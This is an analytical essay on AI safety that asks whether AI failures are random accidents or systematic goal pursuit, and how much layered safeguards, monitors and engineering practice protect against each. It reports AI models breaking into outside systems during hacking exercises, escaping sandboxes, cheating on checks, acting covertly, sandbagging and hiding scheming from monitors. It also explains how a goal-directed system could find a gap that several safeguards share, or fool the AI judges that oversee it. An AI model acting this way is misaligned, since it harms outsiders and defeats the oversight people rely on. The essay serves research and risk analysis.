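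In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four more serious incidents, in which Claude models broke into outside computer systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, many of them from work unrelated to hacking, and found no other case as severe, which gives a rate of about one incident per 120 million transcripts.

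The company also rebuilt the situation that Mythos 5 had faced and ran several models in it. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The incidents were therefore rare mainly because a model seldom has instructions to hack something, an open connection to the real internet and an exercise with no legitimate solution all at once.

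Repairing the configuration is worthwhile, and Anthropic believes that properly isolated exercises would have prevented all four incidents. But the repair would leave the tendency to misbehave in place for the next unusual situation. An engineer who saw only the first figure might miss this and treat the incidents as freak accidents. Anthropic's tests before release gave no warning of misconduct this severe, because none combined an impossible exercise with mixed signals about whether the targets were real. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains that the company has since raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low.

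Mythos Preview shows a similar gap on a smaller scale. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of Anthropic's findings on that model, reports that monitors found it circumventing restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 outputs. In a test of destructive actions, where the testers supplied the beginning of the model's response, it behaved destructively 18 to 25% of the time. The two figures measure somewhat different acts, so their ratio would be misleading, and neither rate is a good predictor of the other.

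A single run can also make a model look safer than it is. In one of the four incidents, an unreleased research model stopped its attack as soon as it realised its target was real. But when Anthropic restarted the model from earlier points in the same transcript, it went on attacking in most of the new runs. Researchers have to put a model in the same situation many times to learn what it tends to do.

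### Splitting error into bias and variance

*The Hot Mess of AI* is the most systematic attempt to do this. Hägele and colleagues gave models the same questions over and over and split their errors into two parts, using a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the spread of individual answers around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance:

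error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

A value of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and a value of 1 means its errors have no consistent direction.

Suppose the engineering assistant answers a multiple-choice question 30 times, and the right answer is A. We can write each answer as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others. The squared distance between a wrong answer and the right one is 2, because two of the four numbers are off by 1. If the assistant answers A 15 times and B 15 times, half its answers are wrong, so its average squared error is 1. Its average answer is ½ for A and ½ for B, so bias² is (½)² + (½)² = 0.5. The other half of the error is variance, so the assistant's error-incoherence is 50%.

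| Thirty answers (A is right) | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B every time | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| A 15 times, B 15 times | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| A 15 times; B, C and D 5 times each | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 67% |
| A 27 times, B 3 times | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

The study's main measure uses the probability that a model assigns to each option and a measure of distance other than squared error, but Hägele and colleagues found the same broad patterns when they used squared errors.

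The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, which were current in the summer of 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about how an AI should behave in safety-related situations. The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the science and general-knowledge questions, they also varied the worked examples in the prompt between attempts.

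Hägele and colleagues' most robust finding is that errors became less consistent as models reasoned longer or took more actions, which held for every task and model they measured. Model size had a less regular effect. On easy general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, though the researchers call the upward trend noisy. The larger models still made fewer mistakes overall. On the hard questions, their bias shrank faster than their variance, so variance made up a greater share of the remaining error.

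The same thing happened in a simplified experiment on goals, in which the researchers trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks were much better at heading for the right point, but their reliability in reaching it improved more slowly. If advanced AI develops in the same way, it will learn the right goal before it can pursue any goal consistently. Hägele and colleagues imagine a system that causes a meltdown at a nuclear power plant because it gets distracted by French poetry while trying to run the plant.

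When the researchers averaged o4-mini's answers in groups, variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and bias did not change. In the third row of the table, averaging groups of ten would cut the variance from 0.67 to 0.067, and error-incoherence would drop to about 17%. The assistant's makers could catch burst tanks by asking for ten designs and comparing them. This would not remove the needless live connections, since most of the ten designs would have one. Averaging is also of little use once a system acts in the world, because an action such as running a power plant can't be repeated ten times and averaged.

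### What the measure leaves out

Critics have objected that a model with a high variance share can still have a harmful bias. The measure is a ratio, so it can rise when a model becomes more erratic even if its bias stays the same.

This matters most where small effects add up. Suppose each of the steering assistant's designs raises people's dependence on it by one unit on average, with a standard deviation of ten units. Bias² is 1 and variance is 100, so error-incoherence is 99%, and anyone who examined a few designs would see mostly random variation. Over 10,000 designs, the systematic 1% of the error adds up to 10,000 units, while the random parts mostly cancel, typically leaving a total of about 1,000.

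Some harms do not average out. If a tank bursts in one town, an unnecessarily strong tank in another does not offset the damage. Variance causes the harm in accidents of this kind, and Hägele and colleagues are right to worry about it.

The last row of the table shows a related problem. The assistant gives the same wrong answer every time it errs, yet the measure counts 90% of its error as incoherent because it usually answers correctly. In general, if a model has only one way of going wrong and does so in a share e of its attempts, its error-incoherence on that question is 1 − e. In Anthropic's rebuilt hacking exercise, Mythos 5 acted harmfully in about 80% of runs, and the newer models did so in about 30%. If each run counts simply as harmful or harmless, error-incoherence is about 20% for Mythos 5 and about 70% for the newer models. The newer models would count as much more incoherent,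 although they only take the same kind of harmful action less often. A falling error rate can raise the measure in this way whatever the motive behind the errors.

For the same reason, the study has little bearing on deceptive systems. A system that sabotaged one project in a million at random, to avoid getting caught, would have an error-incoherence of almost 100% on those projects. One that waited for a real opportunity would answer the science questions correctly and contribute no error. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs tasks with well-defined right answers, which limits what they can measure about open-ended goals and hidden objectives. They also don't think the objectives behind their tasks were seriously wrong. They therefore left out most of what Gray Swan measures, since reward hacking arises when a system can score well without doing the intended task.

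Longer reasoning may be more inconsistent partly because models reason longer about harder questions, but difficulty does not explain the whole link. For each science question, Hägele and colleagues compared the attempts with more reasoning than usual for that question with the attempts that had less, so both groups faced the same difficulty. The longer attempts were substantially more inconsistent, even though both groups were about equally accurate. They found the same when they compared software repairs that took more or fewer actions.

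When the researchers instructed models to reason longer, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, so reasoning may not cause the inconsistency. A more plausible explanation is that a model sometimes goes off track early in an attempt and reasons at length as a result. The paper does not investigate the mechanism.

Critics also complain that variance lumps together several kinds of failure. A model may guess because it doesn't know the answer, or know the answer but slip. It may also vary its methods while pursuing a single end. The steering assistant might put a live connection in one design, a maintenance schedule that only it can calculate in the next, and a part that only it can specify in a third. A researcher would find high variance in the features themselves but almost none in how hard they made it to switch the assistant off. Researchers can therefore detect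 a goal this way only if they have thought to score the outcome it concerns.

Despite these objections, the study is good evidence that 2025's models often made inconsistent mistakes on long, hard tasks, which is a reason not to read a deliberate plan into every alarming failure. It is a weak basis for forecasting how catastrophes will arise from much more capable systems, because its method can't detect the systems that would disprove the forecast.

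### Did training remove the tendency or make it rarer?

The rate of sandbox escapes fell from 39% to 3.1%, but failure rates alone can't show why. The newer models may be less inclined to escape, or they may have learned to hold back in situations that resemble Anthropic's tests.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, published a study of how training affects covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test. The researchers counted covert actions because they could not measure scheming itself. They taught two OpenAI models a set of written principles against deception and trained them to reason about the principles before acting. Across 26 tests that differed from the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

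This is roughly a thirtyfold improvement, or about one and a half nines of reliability. A model with a 0.4% rate would still act covertly about 4,000 times in a million such situations.

Some findings suggest that the training changed more than the models' surface behaviour. The improvement carried over to unfamiliar tests, and the training largely stopped models from pursuing a hidden goal that the researchers had planted beforehand. But further red-teaming still found misbehaviour. The researchers also showed that models acted covertly less often when they were aware of being tested than when they were not, and they could not rule out that this awareness explained part of the improvement.

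Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research and worked on the study, says training against scheming is hard because trainers can penalise only the scheming they catch, and a model can avoid the penalty either by giving up scheming or by hiding it better. OpenAI gave the same warning when it announced the results. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, thinks ordinary training may already teach some models to hide what they do. He told IT Brew that models know about the monitors in their training environments, and that evading them can be the most efficient way to earn the reward.

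As with the deceptive assistant, a model that rarely acts covertly in tests may be unwilling to do so, or it may rarely believe that nobody is watching. If the training only made o3 better at spotting tests, much of the improvement would disappear once the model was deployed.

The training probably did more than teach the model to spot tests. A model that had learned only that would have had little reason to drop the planted goal in so many tests, unless it spotted nearly all of them. This explanation is harder to rule out for a newer model that suspects a test most of the time. Researchers can investigate it by changing how realistic a test seems and checking whether the rate of misbehavior changes, as OpenAI and Apollo did. They can also apply the blocking test, which trains a model against one covert method and then checks whether it takes up another that the training never mentioned.

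### Where the evidence falls

All four combinations of rare or frequent and random or systematic now have real examples.

| | Random | Systematic |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | Claude Haiku 4.5 submits a form because it expects another confirmation page. | Claude models break into outside systems to finish a hacking exercise. |
| Frequent | Models give varying wrong answers to hard questions. | Agents cheat to pass a check, in up to 62.8% of runs. |

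The evidence is strongest in the bottom row, since frequent failures are easy to count. Whether a failure belongs in the top row depends on the input distribution used. Mythos 5's break-in is rare among 481 million transcripts but frequent in the rebuilt exercise, so it could go in either systematic cell. The argument for putting Haiku's mistaken submission under "random" is based on its apparent reason for acting, since no one has published how often it makes that mistake.

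The systematic column also needs a qualification, because in both of its examples the model was trying to complete its task or earn the score attached to it. Anthropic found no sign in the four break-ins that the models had goals beyond the assigned exercise, coordinated with one another or tried to evade oversight. Their separate actions did serve a common unintended aim, to succeed regardless of harm to outsiders, but that aim came from the task and ended with it. Researchers have not found one goal that persists from task to task even in emergent misalignment, which affects much more of a model's behaviour. Nobody has yet confirmed a case like the hidden override in the power grid, where a model behaves well for a long time in order to act once.

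The rare covert actions that remained after OpenAI and Apollo's training could be random or systematic. If they are scattered at random over the 26 tests, they are probably lapses in following the new principles. If they cluster where a model has the most to gain and the least reason to suspect a test, they matter far more than so few failures otherwise would.

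## Whether reducing vulnerabilities works against a system with goals

A company can protect people against both rare-input failures and systematic goal pursuit even if it cannot tell which one it is facing, for instance with manual controls at a town's pumping station. It is less clear how well such measures work against a system that has its own goals and can look for ways around them.

### The case for ordinary engineering

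Other industries run dangerous machines safely without making every part perfect. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, explain how engineers do this for systems such as flight controls. The engineers describe the environment, list what the system must do, and look for circumstances that could cause harm. They turn these hazards into safety requirements (for example, that no single fault may cause a catastrophe) and check that the requirements cover every hazard. Then they specify how the system will work, verify that the finished system meets the requirements, and write up the whole argument so that others can challenge it.

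According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft has had an accident because verification failed. The failures came from mistakes in the requirements. In the fatal Boeing 737 crashes, for instance, the designers had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor.

Many people think AI developers should copy this. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, quotes Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher who later became its chief futurist (OpenAI, *Event Replay*, 2026). In 2021 Achiam claimed on Twitter that "we'll get there" if AI developers adopt the safety practices common in other engineering fields. He counted himself among the people worried about existential risk, but called that group's wholesale rejection of those practices "one of the dumbest mistakes" such smart people had ever made. In 2022 he asked for specifications hundreds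 of pages long that say how a system should behave in each area of use and how much error is acceptable.

There are two good reasons to expect reducing vulnerabilities to help even if a system has the wrong goal. One is defence in depth, since several poor safeguards can combine into a very good one if they fail independently.

The other reason is that some protections work whatever goals a system has. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a civil nuclear reactor cannot explode like a bomb, because its core does not contain enough fissile material. They consider this a much stronger argument than a calculation that an explosion is unlikely. Manual controls at the pumping station protect the town in the same way. In the risk equation, they reduce vulnerability without changing the hazard.

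Both reasons are convincing for the brittle assistant. For the steering assistant, the second is much more convincing than the first, which assumes that the layers of defense fail independently. The shortage of fissile material doesn't depend on that assumption.

### When safeguards share a gap

Suppose the assistant's makers use three safeguards, each of which misses 1% of dangerous designs. If the misses are independent, one dangerous design in a million gets past all three. If all three miss the same designs, one in a hundred gets through, the same as with a single safeguard.

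These figures apply to dangerous designs that turn up at random, but the steering assistant chooses its designs. If it knows one way to hide an override that all three safeguards miss, it can use it every time and almost always succeed, even if such designs are only a millionth of all dangerous designs. The makers therefore need to know whether the safeguards share a gap and whether the assistant can find it, and the average miss rate doesn't show either of these things.

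Finding the gap may be hard, though. Even when the misses coincide completely, an assistant that has to guess has only a 1% chance of getting its first attempt through. If the makers stop using the assistant as soon as they catch it, it gets no second attempt. If they reject the design and ask for another, it has an even chance of success within 69 attempts when the misses coincide, and within about 690,000 when they are independent. An assistant that learned from each rejection would need fewer. Layers therefore help against a system with goals, provided that it cannot keep trying.

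OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) warns that a model's persistence gives it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. While a few staff were using a model trained for long tasks, the company saw failures that its earlier tests had missed and paused access. It then built new tests from those failures and added monitoring that covers whole sequences of actions.

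In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) examined which of seven conditions might make each of seven alignment techniques fail, to find the weaknesses the techniques share. They relied on argument and published results because nobody has measured most of these failures. The three cheapest techniques, which train a model on feedback from people, another AI system or a weaker supervisor, share almost all their weaknesses. Deceptive alignment that emerges early in training could defeat five of the seven techniques, although the paper's summary table lists one of the five as unaffected. Six of the seven could fail if models generalise from their alignment training in dangerous ways.

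Their most promising combination pairs debate with representation engineering. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, which might expose a deceptive system but would fail if the two colluded. In representation engineering, developers find and alter the internal activity that corresponds to a concept such as honesty. This avoids the risk of collusion because it needs no second AI system, but a deceptive model might trick it. The two techniques still share one weakness in the table, since a model could learn to be honest only in situations that resemble its training. A misgeneralized goal would also show itself in situations unlike the training.

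A list of this kind is more informative about accidental failures than about failures that a system plans. Two safeguards might almost never fail together by chance, but a capable system could wait for one to fail and then cause the other to fail. Dung and Mai's advice to prefer techniques with different weaknesses is still good, because the system then has to discover more weaknesses and arrange more failures.

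The same advice applies to AI monitors. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), a mathematical treatment of AI in finance, recommends building monitors on different underlying models instead of running more copies of one. It also recommends using defensive AI mainly for prevention, such as removing dangerous permissions and setting hard limits in advance. In its model, detection and response help with ordinary, reversible losses but do not directly reduce the chance of a sudden irreversible one. A financial model is weak evidence about AI takeover, but the argument for prevention applies there too, because people cannot respond after a catastrophe has removed their ability to do so.

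### Why Byrnes answers both no and yes

Byrnes, now an AI safety researcher, worked as a physicist at an engineering firm from 2015 to 2021. His colleagues there built high-reliability systems, though he did not. One was a sensor package for the Parker Solar Probe, which had to work inside the sun's outer atmosphere.

His colleagues knew exactly what each part had to do and what heat, vibration and radiation it would meet. They understood the device well enough to predict its performance from the tolerances of its components. Each test produced many measurements to compare with those predictions, rather than just a pass or a fail, so a mismatch could reveal something nobody had thought of. The probe's sensor worked on its first real use, although no one could test it in the sun's atmosphere beforehand.

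Byrnes argues that these methods do not transfer directly to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that could, for instance, found and run an innovative company by itself. He imagines an AGI that does what Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. In 1994 nobody could have written a specification for running a modern cloud computing business, because no such business existed. The AGI would be so valuable because it would do things nobody had thought of, so nobody could say in advance exactly what it should be doing.

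Byrnes argues that it is not enough for the specification to list what the AGI must not do, such as break the law. He says an AGI that follows the letter of such a list will find loopholes, however long the list is, while one that follows its spirit would do just as well with the single item "Don't do bad things" as with 300 pages.

The second half of that answer goes too far. Even a well-meaning employee benefits from a manual, because good intentions do not tell anyone how a particular company wants to trade speed against caution. But a manual does not make an employee well-meaning, and Byrnes is right that nobody knows how to guarantee this in an AGI. (Carlsmith's hope that refusals can tolerate some error is relevant here, since a list with a few loopholes may be good enough if the system is not searching for them.)

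Byrnes hopes that high-reliability engineering will eventually apply in another sense. At some point AGIs will have their first opportunity to entrench their power irreversibly, and, like the probe, they will have to work the first time. He regards his former colleagues' practices as the bare minimum for this. The specification would probably describe the AGI's motives or disposition, and engineers would need to understand those motives well enough to predict its behaviour in situations they could not test. He does not know how to achieve this, and he doubts that any AI company has the ability, culture or time.

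Achiam and Byrnes therefore disagree more about where engineers should apply rigour than about whether they need it. One commenter on the post suggested that Achiam's view appeals to people who work on current models because much of the safety work at AI companies already consists of writing an ever longer specification of how a chatbot should behave. In the commenter's view, this makes the claim that AGI will be different sound abstract.

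Byrnes also denies that gradual progress would solve the problem. If physicists feared that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere, he says, it would not help to test one with a tenth of the yield, then two tenths. This is a good objection if the testers record only whether the atmosphere caught fire. But physicists who measured the temperature of each small explosion, and had a theory of how hot the air must be to ignite, could learn a great deal from the same tests. For gradual progress to be useful in the same way, AI developers would need to measure something that changes before a catastrophe occurs and know how the two are related.

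### Narrow parts, many copies and an off switch

Another commenter thought Byrnes was asking too much of engineering. The commenter argued that car makers can build safe cars without solving every problem that cars cause for society. AI developers could likewise aim for high reliability on much narrower tasks, such as making a single model response resist certain kinds of hack 99.99% of the time.

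Byrnes replied that this is like a plan for safe cars that covers only driving on a warm, dry indoor track at under 10 kilometres an hour. A car might be 99.99% reliable there but 10% reliable at high speed in cold rain. He calls a system reliable if it works in a particular situation and robust if it keeps working when the situation changes. He thinks language models are much better at reliability than at robustness.

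The reply is fair for parts that must exercise judgement, such as a monitor that reads the assistant's designs, because the assistant will produce new kinds of design as it improves. It is weaker for parts whose job never changes. One commenter gave the example of a switch that cuts power to a data centre and isn't connected to any network. Engineers can make such a switch extremely reliable without predicting anything about the AI system. Another commenter drew on the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, whose methods specify the states a system must never enter. For example, if lightning would destroy a device, its makers can require that it never be outside during a thunderstorm without specifying everything else it does.

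An off switch is useful only if people can manage without the system it turns off. The steering assistant's live connections would make the operators hesitate to use the switch, so the makers would have to treat "the town cannot run without the assistant" as one of the states to prevent.

A third suggestion was to use powerful AI only where its effects are limited, such as in producing mathematical proofs. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend adding a guard, a simple and well-tested component that checks the main system's output, when a result is hard to produce but easy to check. Proofs fit this description because a computer can check them one step at a time. Checking a power grid design for a hidden override may be almost as hard as designing the grid, so a guard offers much less protection there. Byrnes expects enormous demand for AI that can run companies without supervision, which also counts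 against relying on narrow systems alone.

Another commenter proposed using many copies of a system to check one another. If AGIs are aligned 99.9% of the time, people could build a reliable whole from unreliable parts, as they already do with institutions. If the copies fail independently, a majority of three would be wrong about three times in a million. But if the same input makes every copy fail, the majority will be wrong one time in a thousand, as often as a single copy. Copies of one model are more likely than any other safeguard to share a gap. The commenter recognised part of the difficulty, noting that someone would have to monitor the systems doing the checking.

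### What engineers from other fields make of AI

Bloomfield and Rushby, who describe themselves as outsiders to AI, do not think its developers can reach aviation's standards by trying harder at what they do now. Extreme risks call for failure rates such as one in a billion per hour. To demonstrate that rate by testing alone, engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years, by the rule of three. Aviation engineers can accept such low rates because they understand in detail how their systems work.

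That understanding is missing for systems that learn from data. Developers must rely on red-teaming and random tests, which Bloomfield and Rushby say give very low confidence. They also criticise the safety frameworks they had examined by 2024, in which companies responded to a problem by adjusting the model itself, an approach they compare to "the fox guarding the henhouse". They would prefer to surround the model with guards and with backup systems developed independently by different teams. They say this diversity certainly increases reliability, but engineers cannot assume that failures are independent, so it is very hard to show how much a particular backup helps.

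Their account of guards suggests a way to deal with the steering assistant. Operators can keep a nuclear reactor within safe limits by measuring a few things, such as pressure, temperature and flow, without following everything in the core. The assistant's makers could similarly measure how many days each town can supply its own water with the assistant switched off, and stop new projects when that number falls. They would not need to know whether a live connection, a maintenance schedule or some new feature caused the drop. But this guard protects only against harms that somebody has thought to measure. A reactor has a few well-understood ways of becoming dangerous, but nobody has a comparable list for a system with an unknown goal.

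A former reliability engineer at ExxonMobil is more pessimistic. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in December 2025 as one person's views, applies the oil industry's methods to AI. Oil companies sort risks by probability and consequence, usually to the nearest power of ten. The largest risk from a single source that they routinely accept is very roughly a one in 10,000 chance per year of killing one person. In a 2023 survey, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5 to 10%. For comparison, the physicist Arthur Compton decided he would leave the Manhattan Project if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was above three in a million.

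The reviewer guesses that an international ban on superintelligence would cut the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and that massive investment in alignment research would cut it by another factor of 10. If the risk starts at 5%, the best case is one in 20,000, about 17 times Compton's limit. None of these numbers is a measured failure rate, and the survey answers are opinions about an event that has never happened, so the calculation mainly shows how far apart the two industries' standards are.

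The review's distinction between evident and hidden failures is more useful. A driver notices a flat tyre at once, but may not discover that the spare is flat until they need it. Evident failures are easier to correct because they give operators feedback. The reviewer worries that AI developers can turn evident failures into hidden ones by training models to pass tests for deception. Hobbhahn sees the same danger in training against scheming.

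The reviewer concludes that people mostly cannot mitigate a hostile superintelligence and should put their effort into not building one.

### Judges and monitors under pressure

If AI systems have wrong goals, robustness may matter more, because developers use other AI systems to train and monitor them. The research non-profit FAR.AI made this argument in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). The paper distinguishes the main system, which acts in the world, from helper systems, such as the scoring networks that judge its outputs. A main system with good goals might be safe even if outsiders could fool it. But if the main system can fool a helper, the helper may reward a wrong goal or fail to report one.

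Training also constantly encourages reward hacking, in which the main system exploits a scoring network's mistakes, even if it has no goal of deceiving anyone. FAR.AI therefore rated the risk of exploitation as high for scoring networks, and as low to medium for tools that developers use only to inspect a finished model. Inspection tools are safer because the main system gets no reward for fooling them and little chance to learn how. They lose some of that advantage if developers keep adjusting a model until it passes inspection.

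FAR.AI's best evidence came from KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. Researchers trained an opponent to look for KataGo's weaknesses, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and the opponent beat a superhuman version of it in 97% of games. A later opponent won 76% of games even when KataGo examined 10 million positions, although about 2,000 are enough to make it strongly superhuman. KataGo's average performance was almost useless for predicting how it would do against an opponent looking for weaknesses, and the same is true of the average performance of the three safeguards.

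In 2023 FAR.AI gave a 20% chance that researchers would solve the problem before AI transformed society, 45% that they would solve it afterwards, and 35% that they never would. It was most enthusiastic about alignment methods that could tolerate flaws in helper systems. Developers have since made some progress. AI Frontiers' *Can We Stop Bad Actors From Manipulating AI?* reports that everyday users are now much less likely to get past the defences of company-hosted models, but that determined experts still can. A capable AI system trying to get past a monitor would be more like those experts than like everyday users.

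Some alignment researchers said FAR.AI's argument does not hold in low-stakes settings, where no single mistake is catastrophic and people have time to correct mistakes. They said a scoring network only needs to be right about the outputs that the main system is currently producing. If the main system finds an output that the network overrates, human reviewers will see it and mark it down, and the network will learn from the correction. On this view, a fragile scoring network means that training needs more human feedback, but it does not make the result dangerous.

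Researchers on FAR.AI's side answered that people may not be able to supply feedback quickly enough. They also worried that if training rewards bad behaviour even briefly before that feedback arrives, it may strengthen some part of the system that works against its makers. Later corrections might then teach that part to hide instead of removing it.

The critics seem right about errors that reviewers can recognise. If the assistant learns to win high scores with well-formatted nonsense, the reviewers will soon correct it. Live connections are harder to correct because the reviewers approve them. More feedback from the same people would only make the scoring network better at predicting their mistake. In that case the human judges, rather than the scoring network, need to become more robust, for instance by reviewing a thousand projects together instead of one at a time.

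The two sides disagree much less about high-stakes settings. If a monitor is supposed to stop an assistant from putting a hidden override in a national power grid, the assistant has to fool the monitor only once, and feedback afterwards may come too late.

Hendrycks, whose work supplied much of the case for reducing vulnerability, continues to stress rare events. In his textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, he writes that any competent risk management has to consider low-probability, high-impact events. He also contributed to Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which treats defining a system's purpose, building the system and verifying it as parts of one research programme. His contribution does not show how he would divide a budget among the three.

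### Dividing the effort

Someone who expects catastrophes to come from rare accidents should spend most of the budget on robustness and a variety of safeguards. Even safeguards that share many weaknesses are worth having, because accidents aren't aimed at those weaknesses. If wrong goals seem the more likely cause, more of the budget should go to shaping those goals, to judges that are hard to fool, and to limits that hold regardless of the system's goals.

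How dangerous each kind of failure is does not settle the division, because work on one may achieve more than work on the other. Let A be the expected harm from accidents and D the expected harm from wrong goals. Suppose a year of work on robustness would remove half of A and 5% of D, while a year of work on shaping goals would remove 20% of D and none of A. Robustness is then the better choice if

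0.5A + 0.05D > 0.2D, or equivalently A > 0.3D.

With these invented numbers, a person should still choose robustness if they think wrong goals are three times as dangerous as accidents, but not if they think wrong goals are ten times as dangerous. So two people who agree about the danger can still divide the money differently if one is more hopeful about changing a system's goals. The numbers would also change as the work went on, because the first improvements are usually the cheapest.

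Current evidence is mixed. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that no study has shown a deployed model with a lasting objective incompatible with human safety or control. But in staged tests, models have hidden their abilities, weakened oversight and resisted correction. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which is fairly positive about the alignment of current models, argues that developers will probably succeed if they only have to train away misconduct that is easy to detect. It describes this as the easiest possible situation. If so, extra research on goals is most valuable for misconduct that is hard to detect. Such misconduct will not produce clear evidence in time, which is a reason to start the research before the evidence is clear.

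Monitoring is useful against both rare-input failures and systematic goal pursuit, but its value depends on how people respond to alarms. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes monitoring more as a way to detect and report problems than as a direct way to reduce risk, and calls current external safeguards brittle. A monitoring budget therefore has to include people with time to investigate and authority to stop the system.

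The two pictures give conflicting advice to developers who catch a failure. If the failure was an accident, they should train the system on it as soon as possible. If it came from a wrong goal, they should first find out what the system was trying to achieve, because training might only teach it to hide that goal. Developers who cannot tell which kind of failure they have caught could train on some of the failures and use the rest to test whether the system has changed or has only learned which cases they know about.
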